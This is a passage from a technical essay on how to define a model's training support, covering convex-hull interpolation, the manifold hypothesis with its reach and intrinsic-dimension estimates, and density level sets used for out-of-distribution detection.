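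The table also gives a reason not to treat hull membership as a sign of a good representation. A trained network's features are far more useful for classifying photographs than random sums of pixels. Yet with 30 features, 22% of ImageNet test images fall inside the hull when the features are random sums, and 1% do when they come from the trained network.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had already found every test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 outside the hull in pixel space. The same was true of CIFAR-10 in a 64-dimensional layer of a trained network. Yousefzadeh also measured the distance from each image to the nearest point of the hull. For CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was at a Euclidean distance of about 3,500 in pixel values. The hull's diameter, the largest distance between two training images, was 13,621. The paper reports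 the farthest distance as about 27% of the diameter, but dividing the two figures gives 26%.

Yousefzadeh calls this a moderate degree of extrapolation, partly because random images would be much farther out, and states that shuffling the pixel values raises the distances by orders of magnitude. That can't be true for the farthest images. If all 3,072 pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 255, an image is about 4,100 from uniform mid-gray, and the hull of 50,000 such images comes very close to mid-gray. A random image is therefore at most about 4,100 from the hull, which is not much more than 3,500.

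Being inside the convex hull would limit the error on these images very little. The average distance between two CIFAR-10 training images is 4,838, and the closest pair are 701 apart. Suppose a test image were an average of training images 4,000 away from it. The curvature bound would guarantee an error of at most 0.1 only if the function departed from a straight line by no more than 0.1 over that whole distance. The probability that a photograph shows a cat is much less linear in the pixels than that.

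### The reply from compressed features

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that models in current use extrapolate, and that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a model generalizes. The first conclusion follows from their definition and their counts, but the second goes further than their experiments, which count points without measuring errors. Networks classify these test images well even though nearly all the images are outside the hull, so networks can be accurate there. But comparing errors inside and outside the hull would require a fair number of images in both groups, and few are inside.

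Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the first conclusion and supplies the comparison missing from the second. The argument starts from the fact that a curved surface can have few dimensions and still spread through many. For example, if two neurons each respond most strongly to a different value of one quantity, their pair of responses traces a curve as that quantity varies. A value between two training values is inside their hull on the original line, but the pair of responses to it is outside the hull of the responses to the training values.

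To look for such a surface in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained several classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) to reproduce those 128 values from 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, then fed the reconstructed values to the rest of the classifier. With 4 or 8 numbers, accuracy was about the same as before. In these compressed spaces, the great majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images, so the networks interpolate by Balestriero and colleagues' definition.

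This also explains why Yousefzadeh found "no trace" of a low-dimensional surface in the 64-dimensional layer. Testing hull membership in the layer's own coordinates can't detect a curved surface, just as it can't detect the ring.

But high membership in 4 or 8 dimensions is almost automatic. For Gaussian data, which have no classes and no structure to learn, the depth bound from the previous section shows that about 570 training points in 4 dimensions, or 11,000 in 8, are enough to give a typical new point an even chance of falling inside the hull. These datasets have at least 50,000. In 16 dimensions, the bound puts the number needed between 16,000 and 1.5 million, and Bonnasse-Gahot found about half of the test images inside. Membership is just as high with an untrained network. Balestriero and colleagues found 88% to 94% of test images inside the hull when they used 10 features from a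 ResNet18 with random weights.

Whether a test image falls inside the hull in the compressed space also depends on which of many equally good autoencoders training produced. Suppose the narrow layer holds two numbers, u and v. Another autoencoder could store u and v + u² instead and subtract u² before reconstructing. It would reproduce the 128 values equally well, and the classifier's accuracy would be identical. But straight lines in the old space can become parabolas in the new one, so test images can move into or out of the hull.

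Plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions can make points look like interpolations when they aren't. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to plot all the corners of an eight-dimensional cube in two dimensions. No corner of the cube is an average of the others, but many appear to lie among the others in the plots.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) shows how much we can assume about a function by choosing its input coordinates. The paper compares sin x with the first five terms of its Taylor series, a polynomial of degree 9. Between −π and π, the two differ by less than 0.007, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. If a model receives sin x and cos x instead of x, values outside the training interval land on the same circle as values inside it, which the paper describes as turning extrapolation into interpolation. This works if the true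 function is periodic, but noisy data from the interval may not be enough to establish that. It also isn't interpolation in the hull sense, because a new point on the circle is outside the hull, as with the ring.

The AI researcher François Chollet holds that networks interpolate along a manifold. Freeborn thinks that Chollet and Balestriero's group are probably both right. Choosing between their two definitions of interpolation means deciding which space matters for errors, and counting the points inside a hull doesn't show which one does.

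Bonnasse-Gahot's second experiment compared errors inside and outside the hull. This was possible because, with 16 numbers in the narrow layer, about half of the test images were inside. Bonnasse-Gahot fitted a statistical model that predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly from whether the image was inside the hull and how far it was from the nearest training image. Distance was the main predictor. In the main MNIST case, being inside the hull also made correct classification more likely, but this effect was unreliable across the other networks and datasets. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, while the network usually classified images correctly if they were just outside the hull but close to a training image. One group of networks, which performed poorly on CIFAR-10, did not fit this pattern under some measures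 of distance.

### Atoms outside the hull

Physicists and chemists had a similar dispute. To simulate a material, they need the forces on its atoms, and accurate quantum calculations of these forces are slow. A machine-learning potential is a model trained on a limited number of such calculations to predict energies and forces. Its input is a long list of numbers describing how each atom's neighbors are arranged. When a potential worked well on a new structure, researchers often explained that the structure's atomic arrangements lay "between" those in the training set, and they often supported this with a two-dimensional plot.

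Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, checked that explanation with the linear program. They used three datasets:

- **Water and ice:** 192,000 atomic environments from liquid water for training, and 2,847 from 54 phases of ice for testing.
- **Six elements:** crystals, surfaces and other structures of lithium, molybdenum, germanium, silicon, nickel and copper, split at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing.
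- **Gold clusters:** simulations of a flat cluster of 13 gold atoms at five temperatures from 50 to 400 kelvin.

Zeni and colleagues reduced each description to its principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. With two components, every test environment was inside the hull of the training environments, as the plots had suggested, but with 10 to 20 components, almost none were. This was true even for the random split of the six elements, where the test structures come from the same source as the training structures. For four of the elements, some test environments stayed inside. Most of these were near-exact copies of training environments, and removing the copies reduced the share inside to zero at about 15 components.

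Zeni and colleagues tested whether the potentials rely on only a few of the components and interpolate in those, as a defender of the hull could argue. They used ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights, on the six elements and the gold clusters. The fits reached their best accuracy only after they included so many components that most test environments were outside the hull. This rules out a linear version of Bonnasse-Gahot's reply, though a nonlinear compression might still find a smaller space.

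In both datasets tested, however, the average error in the predicted forces was larger where the training points around a test environment were sparser. The distance to the nearest training point predicted errors about as well as this density did, and so did the disagreement among five potentials trained on different parts of the data. A simpler density estimate, which ignored the data's low intrinsic dimension, did worse.

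These are averages over groups of atoms. Among atoms with the same density score, errors typically varied by about half of their average, so even a well-sampled region contained some atoms with much larger errors than the rest. The relationship between density and error also changed with the material and how it was described. Density is therefore useful as a warning signal in a simulation, but it is far from a uniform error bound.

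Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show that several standard error estimates for such models share one form. For a linear model with training inputs in the rows of a matrix X, the estimated variance at a new input x is

σ² = α² xᵀ(XᵀX + ς²I)⁻¹x,

where α and ς are constants to calibrate. This measures how far x is from the center of the data, and counts a given distance for more in directions where the data vary less. The estimate rises smoothly with distance and does not jump at the edge of the hull.

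In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits classified printed 0s, 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s, 5s and 8s fairly well but did poorly on printed 6s, 7s and 9s. Accuracy was higher where the printed digits resembled the training data in the network's tangent features, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the printed digits are all outside the pixel hull, as every handwritten test digit was in Yousefzadeh's experiment, hull membership can't distinguish the digits the network classifies well from those it classifies poorly.

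### Text and the points between texts

For language models, the hull test is trivial when applied to raw text. We can represent each text of a fixed length as a list of zeros and ones, with one coordinate for each combination of position and word. Each text is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner lies in the convex hull of the others, so a new text is outside the hull of any training set that does not contain it word for word.

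A language model converts words into embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that can be averaged. The essay *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) applies the hull definition to a model's feature space but does not report how many inputs fall inside the hull.

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tests more directly what happens between known points. It gave six language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, inputs partway between the embeddings of two sentences and tracked the probability of answering "yes" or "no". If that probability varied linearly, it would stay between its values at the two ends. In about 20% of cases, it left that range by more than 0.05 at some point. This shows that the curvature M̂ in the bound above can be large enough to matter in real models, and that correct answers at both ends do not guarantee a sensible one in between.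 The experiment does not test the training hull itself, because the two sentences were not necessarily in the training data.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines extrapolation by distance from the training support instead of by the convex hull. It considers all the models in a class that are perfect on the support, and the worst error any of them can make on a text at most δ away from it. At δ = 0 this error is zero because the definition assumes perfect performance on every text in the support, including those that never appeared in the training set.

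## The manifold view: support as a low-dimensional surface

The convex hull fills the gaps between training points with straight lines. The manifold view fills them along a curved surface instead, because real inputs take up very little of the space around them. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two observations from a standard textbook. Random pixel values practically never form a meaningful image, yet every real image has close neighbors that are also real images, produced by small changes in brightness or contrast. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that such data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

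Suppose a camera photographs a cup on a turntable. As the cup turns, the images trace a closed loop through pixel space, like the ring of twelve training points but in thousands of dimensions. Along this loop, the 15-degree photograph lies between those at 10 and 20 degrees. Averaging those two gives a double exposure with two faint cups, so the 15-degree photograph is not on the straight line between them. It can easily be outside the hull of the whole set.

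Chollet claims that networks interpolate along a "latent manifold". As Freeborn describes it, a network learns to unfold this low-dimensional surface into a space where straight-line interpolation works. Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed features fit this account. Bonnasse-Gahot adds that Chollet prefers to speak of local generalization, which does not stop abruptly at the edge of the hull. Freeborn expects networks to do poorly beyond the surface, so the surface is a candidate for the boundary of the training support.

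### Reach and tubes

A manifold of dimension k is a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space when one zooms in far enough on any of its points. The ring is a manifold of dimension 1. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) cites a real example in which 3-by-3-pixel patches of photographs are points in nine dimensions but lie close to a two-dimensional surface.

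To say how close to a surface an input must be, we need to know how tightly the surface bends. The reach τ of a surface is the largest number such that every point closer than τ to the surface has a single nearest point on it. The ring has reach 1, because its center is equally close to every point on it. A flat plane has infinite reach. A sharp bend makes the reach small, and so do two sheets of the surface that pass near each other: if the gap between them is g, the reach is at most g/2. For a smooth closed surface, the reach is also the smallest value of

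‖p − q‖² / (2 × distance from q to the tangent plane at p)

over all pairs of points p and q on the surface. On the ring, every pair gives exactly 1.

A tube of width σ is the set of all points within distance σ of the surface. For the ring with σ = 0.1, it is the band between radii 0.9 and 1.1. *Minimax Manifold Estimation* (Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues, 2010) describes why the reach τ limits the useful width. When σ is below τ, the tube splits into flat discs that do not cross, one at each point of the surface and perpendicular to it there. Each input in the tube is then a distorted version of exactly one clean image. Once σ exceeds τ, some inputs, such as the center of the ring, are distorted versions of several clean images.

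A smooth change of encoding with a smooth inverse turns a manifold into another manifold of the same dimension, so the surface meets the requirement of not depending on the encoding, but its reach and the tubes around it do not. Stretching the ring by a factor of ten in one direction turns it into an ellipse with reach 0.1, even though no two points have moved closer together.

Reach can also be used to test Chollet's picture of unfolding. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) generated images by varying only a few known factors, such as size, position and rotation, so that they could calculate the geometry of the surface accurately. They followed the surface through the layers of a β-VAE, a type of autoencoder. In deeper layers the surface became more curved and its reach fell, whereas unfolding should have reduced the curvature. The surfaces for different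 objects did move apart. This evidence comes from one type of small network that learns to reproduce images, so classifiers may behave differently.

### Dimension from nearest neighbors

Nobody can list all the ways ordinary photographs vary, so researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between data points. On a k-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a small distance r of a given point grows like r^k. The distance to the jth nearest neighbor therefore grows like j^(1/k). In 2 dimensions, the 20th neighbor is about 4.5 times as far away as the first, while in 43 dimensions it is about 7% farther away than the first.

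The estimator that Pope and colleagues used turns this around. If T_j is the distance from x to its jth nearest neighbor, and m is the number of neighbors considered, the estimate at x is

k̂(x) = [ (1/(m − 1)) Σ ln(T_m / T_j) ]^(−1), with the sum over j from 1 to m − 1.

The single figure for a dataset was the harmonic mean of k̂(x) over all points. The method assumes that the data density is roughly constant within each small neighborhood.

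| Dataset | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, so even the highest estimate is thousands of times smaller than the ambient dimension. Pope and colleagues also showed that intrinsic dimension affects learning. They trained networks to tell apart two dog breeds in images from a generator whose input is a list of random numbers. When they let more of those numbers vary, the classifier needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little difference to how many examples it needed.

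The estimates are less reliable. The number of freely varying inputs to a generator is an upper limit on the dimension of its images, and with 10 free inputs the estimates for one dog breed were near 10. But with 10,000 images, the estimates for 64 and 128 free inputs were almost the same, between 20 and 32. When Pope and colleagues added noise in 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10, the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197. Three other methods gave 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10 without the added noise.

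Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that the underestimate grows sharply with the true dimension. They also show that the estimates are unreliable for comparing the layers of a network, although researchers often defend biased estimates as good enough for comparisons. Nearly all network layers have a finite Lipschitz constant, so they cannot raise the dimension of their inputs, yet the estimates rise through the early layers of most networks. Given the underestimate, the figures of 26 and 43 for ImageNet are best read as low guesses, and a higher dimension would increase every requirement below.

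### Counting the examples

A k-dimensional ball of radius r has r^k times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so when r < 1, covering the ball of radius 1 with balls of radius r takes at least (1/r)^k of them. If each training example represents the part of the surface within distance r of it, covering a patch of radius 1 takes at least that many examples.

| Intrinsic dimension k | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
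| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 26 | 7 × 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 43 | 9 × 10^12 | 10^43 |

Genovese and colleagues give a matching upper bound: (c/r)^k balls are enough to cover the surface, where c depends on the surface. The exponent is therefore k, regardless of the ambient dimension. By comparison, covering a ball in all 150,528 pixel dimensions at r = 0.5 would take at least 10^45,313 examples. The number of examples needed to cover the surface still grows exponentially with k.

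The same count gives the smallest radius at which a fixed number of balls can cover the patch. For a million balls, that radius is at least 0.01 of the patch's radius for k = 3, 0.59 for k = 26 and 0.73 for k = 43. With a training set the size of ImageNet and k = 43, some images in the patch must therefore be almost three-quarters of its radius from the nearest example. An image can lie between known images along the surface and still be far from all of them, and whether the model is accurate there is a separate question.

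When inputs are spread evenly over the surface, settling for less than full coverage hardly reduces the number of balls needed, since covering 95% of the volume takes at least 95% as many balls as covering all of it. It reduces the number substantially only if most inputs are concentrated in a small part of the surface.

### Testing for a surface

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve if the curve can be as long and bend as sharply as needed. The manifold hypothesis therefore rules out no finite dataset unless it limits both the volume of the surface and its reach.

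Fefferman and colleagues build those limits into a test. The test takes a dimension k, a volume V, a reach τ and an error ε, and measures how well a surface fits by the mean squared distance of the data from it. With high probability, it correctly reports either that a surface with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C fits to within Cε, or that no surface with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ fits to within ε/C. The constant C depends only on k. Both statements can be true of the same data, so borderline cases have no definite answer.

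The number of samples does not depend on the ambient dimension. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is

(V/ε²) × (1/τ^k + 1/(ετ)^(k/2)).

For k = 26, V = 1, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, which allows a typical distance of 0.1 from the surface, this comes to about 8 × 10^33. The running time is exponential in the number of samples. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, add that Fefferman and colleagues do not give the values of key constants, so nobody can run the test in practice. A positive result would also limit only an average distance from the surface, so individual inputs could still be far from it.

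### Estimating where the surface is

A membership test requires an estimate of the surface itself. Genovese and colleagues measure the error of an estimated surface by its Hausdorff distance from the true one, which is the largest distance from any point on either surface to the nearest point on the other. This measure suits a safety argument because a bound on it applies everywhere on the surface.

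They prove that with n samples, the best possible method has a worst-case expected error of about n^(−2/(2+k)), up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Koulakis and Seibold compare this with two other results. When there is little or no noise, Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation*, obtain roughly n^(−s/k) for a surface with s continuous derivatives, where s is at least 3. Methods that piece together flat patches achieve only about n^(−1/k). The exponents are easier to compare as the factor by which the training set must grow to halve the error:

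| k | Genovese and colleagues | Aamari and Levrard, s = 3 | Flat patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5.7 | 2 | 8 |
| 26 | 16,000 | 410 | 7 × 10^7 |
| 43 | 6 million | 21,000 | 9 × 10^12 |

A smoother surface takes fewer samples to find, but only if it is known to be smooth. Koulakis and Seibold tested the rates on images with one to four known factors of variation. A method that fits flat patches to the surface improved at about the rate predicted for such methods. Their autoencoder did no better, and possibly worse. They chose the constants in the bounds to fit the results, so the experiment supports the exponents but can't be used to predict the size of an error. The true constants depend on the reach and volume of the surface, which nobody knows for real photographs.

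Genovese and colleagues also assume that the surface has no edges, that its reach exceeds a known value, and that noise moves each point perpendicular to the surface by less than that value. They call the noise assumption critical and report that other kinds of noise lead to quite different rates. Koulakis and Seibold cite a later result for noise without an upper limit, which requires on the order of (1/σ)^(k+3) samples at noise level σ, or 10^29 samples when k = 26 and σ = 0.1.

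Dependence on the ambient dimension D is harder to avoid in practice than in theory. Genovese and colleagues describe their optimal method as impractical and offer a simple one instead, but its error bound shrinks only like n^(−1/D). For the runway images, which have 128 pixels each, halving that bound takes about 3 × 10^38 times as much data.

Engineers can still train an autoencoder and use its outputs as the surface. The run-time test is quick. It compresses the input, reconstructs it and measures the distance w between the reconstruction and the original. If the learned surface is within Hausdorff distance h of the true one, an input that passes is at most w + h from the true surface. The theorems show how h could shrink as data accumulate, but engineers cannot calculate h from them without knowing their constants.

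### When the dimension varies

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. Brown and colleagues therefore propose that image data lie on several separate surfaces of different dimensions, which they call the union-of-manifolds hypothesis.

Brown and colleagues' evidence for separate surfaces comes from a limitation of generators. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so a generator whose random inputs form one connected region produces one connected set of images. If it produces both 2s and 8s, it must also produce, or come arbitrarily close to producing, things in between. This is a concern for any proof that uses a generator to represent a camera. They compared one generator for a whole dataset with a separate generator for each class, using the same amount of computation. On MNIST, separate generators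 improved the FID score, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 19.1 to 13.5 (lower is better). Splitting the data at random instead worsened the score to 23.7. CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images showed the same pattern. On house numbers, however, the random split scored best, and on CIFAR-100 separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class.

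The estimated dimension also varied widely between classes in every dataset except house numbers. In CIFAR-100, networks were less accurate on classes with a higher estimated dimension, but the correlation was only about −0.25, so dimension accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in accuracy.

A defender of the manifold view can accept all this and apply the covering count to each surface separately. The most complicated surface then accounts for most of the balls, and a single dimension estimate for the whole dataset can hide this. Brown and colleagues mixed equal numbers of two kinds of generated dog pictures, one with 120 free inputs and an estimated dimension of 22, the other with one free input and an estimated dimension of 3. The estimate for the mixture was 5, because the estimator averages inverses, which pulls the result toward the lower dimension. At r = 0.5, covering a patch takes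 at least 32 balls in 5 dimensions and 4 million in 22.

Separate surfaces also limit the reach of the whole set to at most half the smallest gap between them. If two surfaces touch, as Brown and colleagues suspect the 1s and 7s in MNIST might, the reach can fall to zero, and theorems that assume a positive reach then no longer apply. Their hypothesis also doesn't cover the case where the dimension changes within one connected surface, which they consider realistic.

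### Language-model tokens

Robinson and colleagues looked for such changes of dimension in language models, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words). Each token has an embedding in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Robinson and colleagues counted how many other tokens lie within distance r of each one. On a k-dimensional manifold, this count grows like r^k as long as r is below the reach, so a graph of its logarithm against log r is a straight line with slope k. A significant bend in the line means the dimension has changed.

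In tests of four older open models, the manifold hypothesis failed at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B. Most of these tokens were fragments of words or could only begin a word. A few tests of a more tolerant hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall with distance but not to rise, also failed in every model except Pythia.

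About one token in a thousand fails the test, which is enough to refute the claim that the whole set is a manifold with the assumed reach. This is weaker evidence against the claim that most tokens lie on a manifold, although passing the test does not show that a token lies on one. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a surface with a smaller reach would also explain the failures, and that they chose the reach by inspecting graphs for a sample of tokens. A sudden change in token density could also bend the line without any change in dimension. Robinson and colleagues argue mathematically that irregularities can carry through to a model's output, but they did not measure whether prompts containing the failing tokens produce less stable answers.

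The dimension estimated from their slopes varies with distance. For GPT-2, the median estimate was 389 at short distances and 14 at longer ones. For Llemma 7B, the figures were 4,096 and 11. If the dimension itself depends on distance, no single k is correct for the covering count, and a smaller r can increase the exponent as well as the base.

A language model's vocabulary is fixed, so a new input is a new sequence of existing tokens. A surface through the embeddings of individual tokens therefore would not determine which sequences are inside the training support.

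### Noise and the width of the tube

A low-dimensional surface has zero volume in the input space. If a camera adds even a little Gaussian noise to every pixel, the chance that an image lands exactly on the surface is zero, so the surface's coverage is zero. A usable region has to be a tube around the surface that includes nearby points.

The necessary width depends on the ambient dimension. If the noise in each of D pixel values has standard deviation s, it moves an image by about s√D. Almost all of that movement is off the surface, because only k of the D directions run along it. For an ImageNet image with values between 0 and 1 and s = 0.01, the noise moves the image about 3.9 in total, but only about 0.07 along a 43-dimensional surface.

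The distance that noise moves an image hardly varies in high dimensions, just like the distance of Gaussian points from their center. The chances that it is more than s(√D + t) or less than s(√D − t) are each at most e^(−t²/2). A tube 10% wider than 3.9 therefore contains practically every noisy version of a clean image, while a tube 10% narrower than that can exclude practically every noisy version of an image on a nearly flat part of the surface. Gaussian noise is therefore consistent with the manifold view if the tube is wide enough and the reach is even larger.

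The wide tube loosens the error bound. Suppose the model's error grows by L for each unit of distance in one particular direction off the surface. Random noise has a standard deviation of only s in that direction, so it typically adds an error of about Ls. But the tube also contains the point at distance s√D in that direction, where the added error is Ls√D, or 388 times as much for an ImageNet picture. Random noise practically never produces that point, though an attacker who knows the model could, and a uniform error bound has to allow for it. The bound therefore depends on the ambient dimension D through the width of the tube, even though the covering count for the surface does not.

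One remedy is to replace each input with the nearest point on the surface before passing it to the model. Within the reach, that point is unique, so the model gives the same answer everywhere on a disc perpendicular to the surface. If the tube is also narrow compared with the reach, the remaining effect of the noise is roughly the 0.07 along the surface. The error bound then has to hold only on the surface, but the correction requires knowing the surface's location to within less than the size of the noise it removes.

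## The density view: support as the region where data are common

A tube around a surface treats all the points within its width alike, although real inputs crowd some stretches of the surface and hardly ever visit others. The density view draws the boundary by how common inputs are. An input is inside the training support if the training distribution has enough density there. For a threshold λ, the region is the density level set

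S = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}.

Lowering λ enlarges the region, so we can choose λ to make it hold any share 1 − α of the probability, such as 95%. The resulting level set is a minimum-volume set, meaning that no other region with the same probability is smaller. If another region has the same probability, the parts that the two regions do not share must also have equal probability. The level set's part has density at least λ, while the other region's part has density below λ and so takes up more volume to hold the same probability.

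This region seems well suited to a guarantee because its coverage is 1 − α by construction and it leaves out unnecessary volume where the model could be wrong. But p is unknown, so the region has to be estimated from data.

### Estimating the region

The oldest method is the kernel estimate, which places a small bump of width h on each of the n training points and averages the bumps. Wide bumps blur the density, which causes an error of about h² if the density is smooth. With narrow bumps, few training points contribute to the estimate at any location, which causes a random error of about 1/√(nh^d) in d dimensions. The best choice of h gives an error of about n^(−2/(4+d)), so halving the error takes 2^((4+d)/2) times as much data. That is 5.7 times as much in one dimension, 128 times in ten, and 7 × 10^19 times for the 128-pixel runway images.

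Estimating a level set requires locating only its boundary, not estimating the whole density. In 2006, Clayton Scott and Robert Nowak analyzed a direct method that picks, from a family of candidate regions, the smallest one that holds at least a share 1 − α − φ of the training points. The tolerance φ is large enough that, with high probability, no candidate's share of the training points differs from its true probability by more than φ. The chosen region then has a true probability of at least 1 − α − 2φ. It is also no larger than the smallest candidate with true probability at least 1 − α, because that candidate also holds at least a share 1 − α − φ of the training points.

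In high dimensions, a family rich enough to contain a good region needs a large φ or a great deal of data. Suppose, for example, that the candidates consist of small cubes and that each cube should contain at least one training point on average. With 10,000 points in 128 dimensions, each side of a cube must then be at least 0.93 of the full range.

The one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues described in 2001, also avoids estimating the density. It maps the inputs into a feature space and finds the flat boundary that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin. A parameter ν limits the share of training points that may fall on the wrong side. With a Gaussian kernel, the boundary in input space is a level set of a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centered on only some of the training points.

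For images, researchers mostly use deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns an input x into a vector z, and training makes the vectors z follow a standard Gaussian. The density of x is then

log p(x) = log p_z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|,

where p_z is the Gaussian density and the determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes volume near x. A diffusion model instead learns to remove noise from noisy images. The best possible denoiser reveals the direction in which the log density rises fastest, and adding up those changes over many noise levels gives the density itself.

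In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to output the density directly in one step. It computed densities for 50,000 small grayscale photographs in 12 seconds, whereas the usual calculation with a diffusion model took more than three hours. At that speed, a run-time check within 50 milliseconds looks feasible. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs also assigned nearly the same density to each image, even though they were trained on far fewer photographs than worst-case theory requires for such agreement. This shows that the estimate is stable, but two networks of the same design can share a bias, and Guth and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee that their estimate is close to the true density.

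### The empty center

Even an exact density gives a strange region in high dimensions. Take a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions. Its density is highest at the center and falls with the distance r, so that

log p(x) = log p(0) − r²/2.

Samples lie at a distance of about √1000, or 31.6, from the center. Their log density is therefore about 500 nats below the peak, give or take 22. A difference of 500 nats, or natural-log units, is a factor of about 10^217 in density. The level set that holds 95% of the probability is a solid ball of radius 32.8. It includes the center, but a sample has only about a 10^−140 chance of falling within even half the typical distance from it.

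This is because probability equals density times volume. The inner ball has the higher density, but it fills about 10^−317 of the larger ball's volume.

Including an empty center can worsen the uniform error bound, though it does not reduce coverage. Suppose the true function is f(x) = r²/1000. Its value on samples is 1, give or take about 0.04, so a model that always outputs 1 will do well in any test on samples. At the center the true value is 0, so the model's error is 1. The convex hull can also include the center, since by Wendel's formula 2,000 samples have an even chance of enclosing it. A check on distance to the samples would not exclude the center either, because it is about 31.6 from every sample, while two samples are typically 44.7 apart.

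Image models have a counterpart to this center. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images that diffusion models assign the highest densities. They often found cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, even when the training data contained no such images. The models do not produce these images in normal sampling.

### Typical sets

One proposed repair keeps the shell and discards the center. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its samples, and the typical set contains the inputs whose own value is close to that average:

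{x : |−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε}.

For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, ε = 44 nats gives a shell between radii 30.2 and 33.0, which holds 95% of the probability. This shell is not the smallest region with that coverage. Because it excludes roughly the innermost 2% of samples, it must extend slightly farther out to hold 95%, and in 1,000 dimensions that small extension multiplies the volume by about 400. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes this typicality test for image models, using the model's own density in place of the true one.

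The repair excludes the center but still admits many other points that no sample resembles. The vector with all 1,000 coordinates equal to 1 lies at exactly the typical distance, so it passes the test. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) illustrate the general problem with a two-dimensional Gaussian in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They rotate each sample about the center until it lands on the diagonal. The new points all lie on one line, but their densities under the original Gaussian have exactly the same distribution as before, so no test based only on density can distinguish the two sets.

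They also argue that excluding the peak is arbitrary. Consider 100 coin tosses in which heads has probability 0.75. The sequence of 100 heads is the most probable single outcome, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. It is outside the typical set because there are so many sequences with 75 heads. But replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so small size and high coverage can't justify leaving out the peak. I think this objection is weaker for a safety guarantee than for anomaly detection because, as the function r²/1000 illustrates, no data test the model at the center, which is a reason to leave it out.

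Typical sets work when nearly all samples have similar log densities, but Guth and colleagues found that the log densities of photographs vary widely. Across 50,000 test images of 4,096 pixels each, the density varied by a factor of about 10^14,000. The same number of samples from a Gaussian of that dimension would span a factor of only about 10^170. A test that accepts only images with log densities near the average would therefore reject many ordinary photographs, and widening it to accept them all would make it exclude much less.

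*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the theory behind typical sets concerns long sequences of independent draws from one distribution, so applying it to a single image requires turning the image into such a sequence. The paper therefore proposes a more general test.

### Foreign images with higher likelihood

In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested that a system should fit a density to its training inputs and make no prediction where the density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether deep generative models could supply that density. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and then gave it images of house numbers from SVHN. They measured likelihood, the density that the fitted model assigns to an input, in bits per dimension, where lower values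 mean higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Foreign images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

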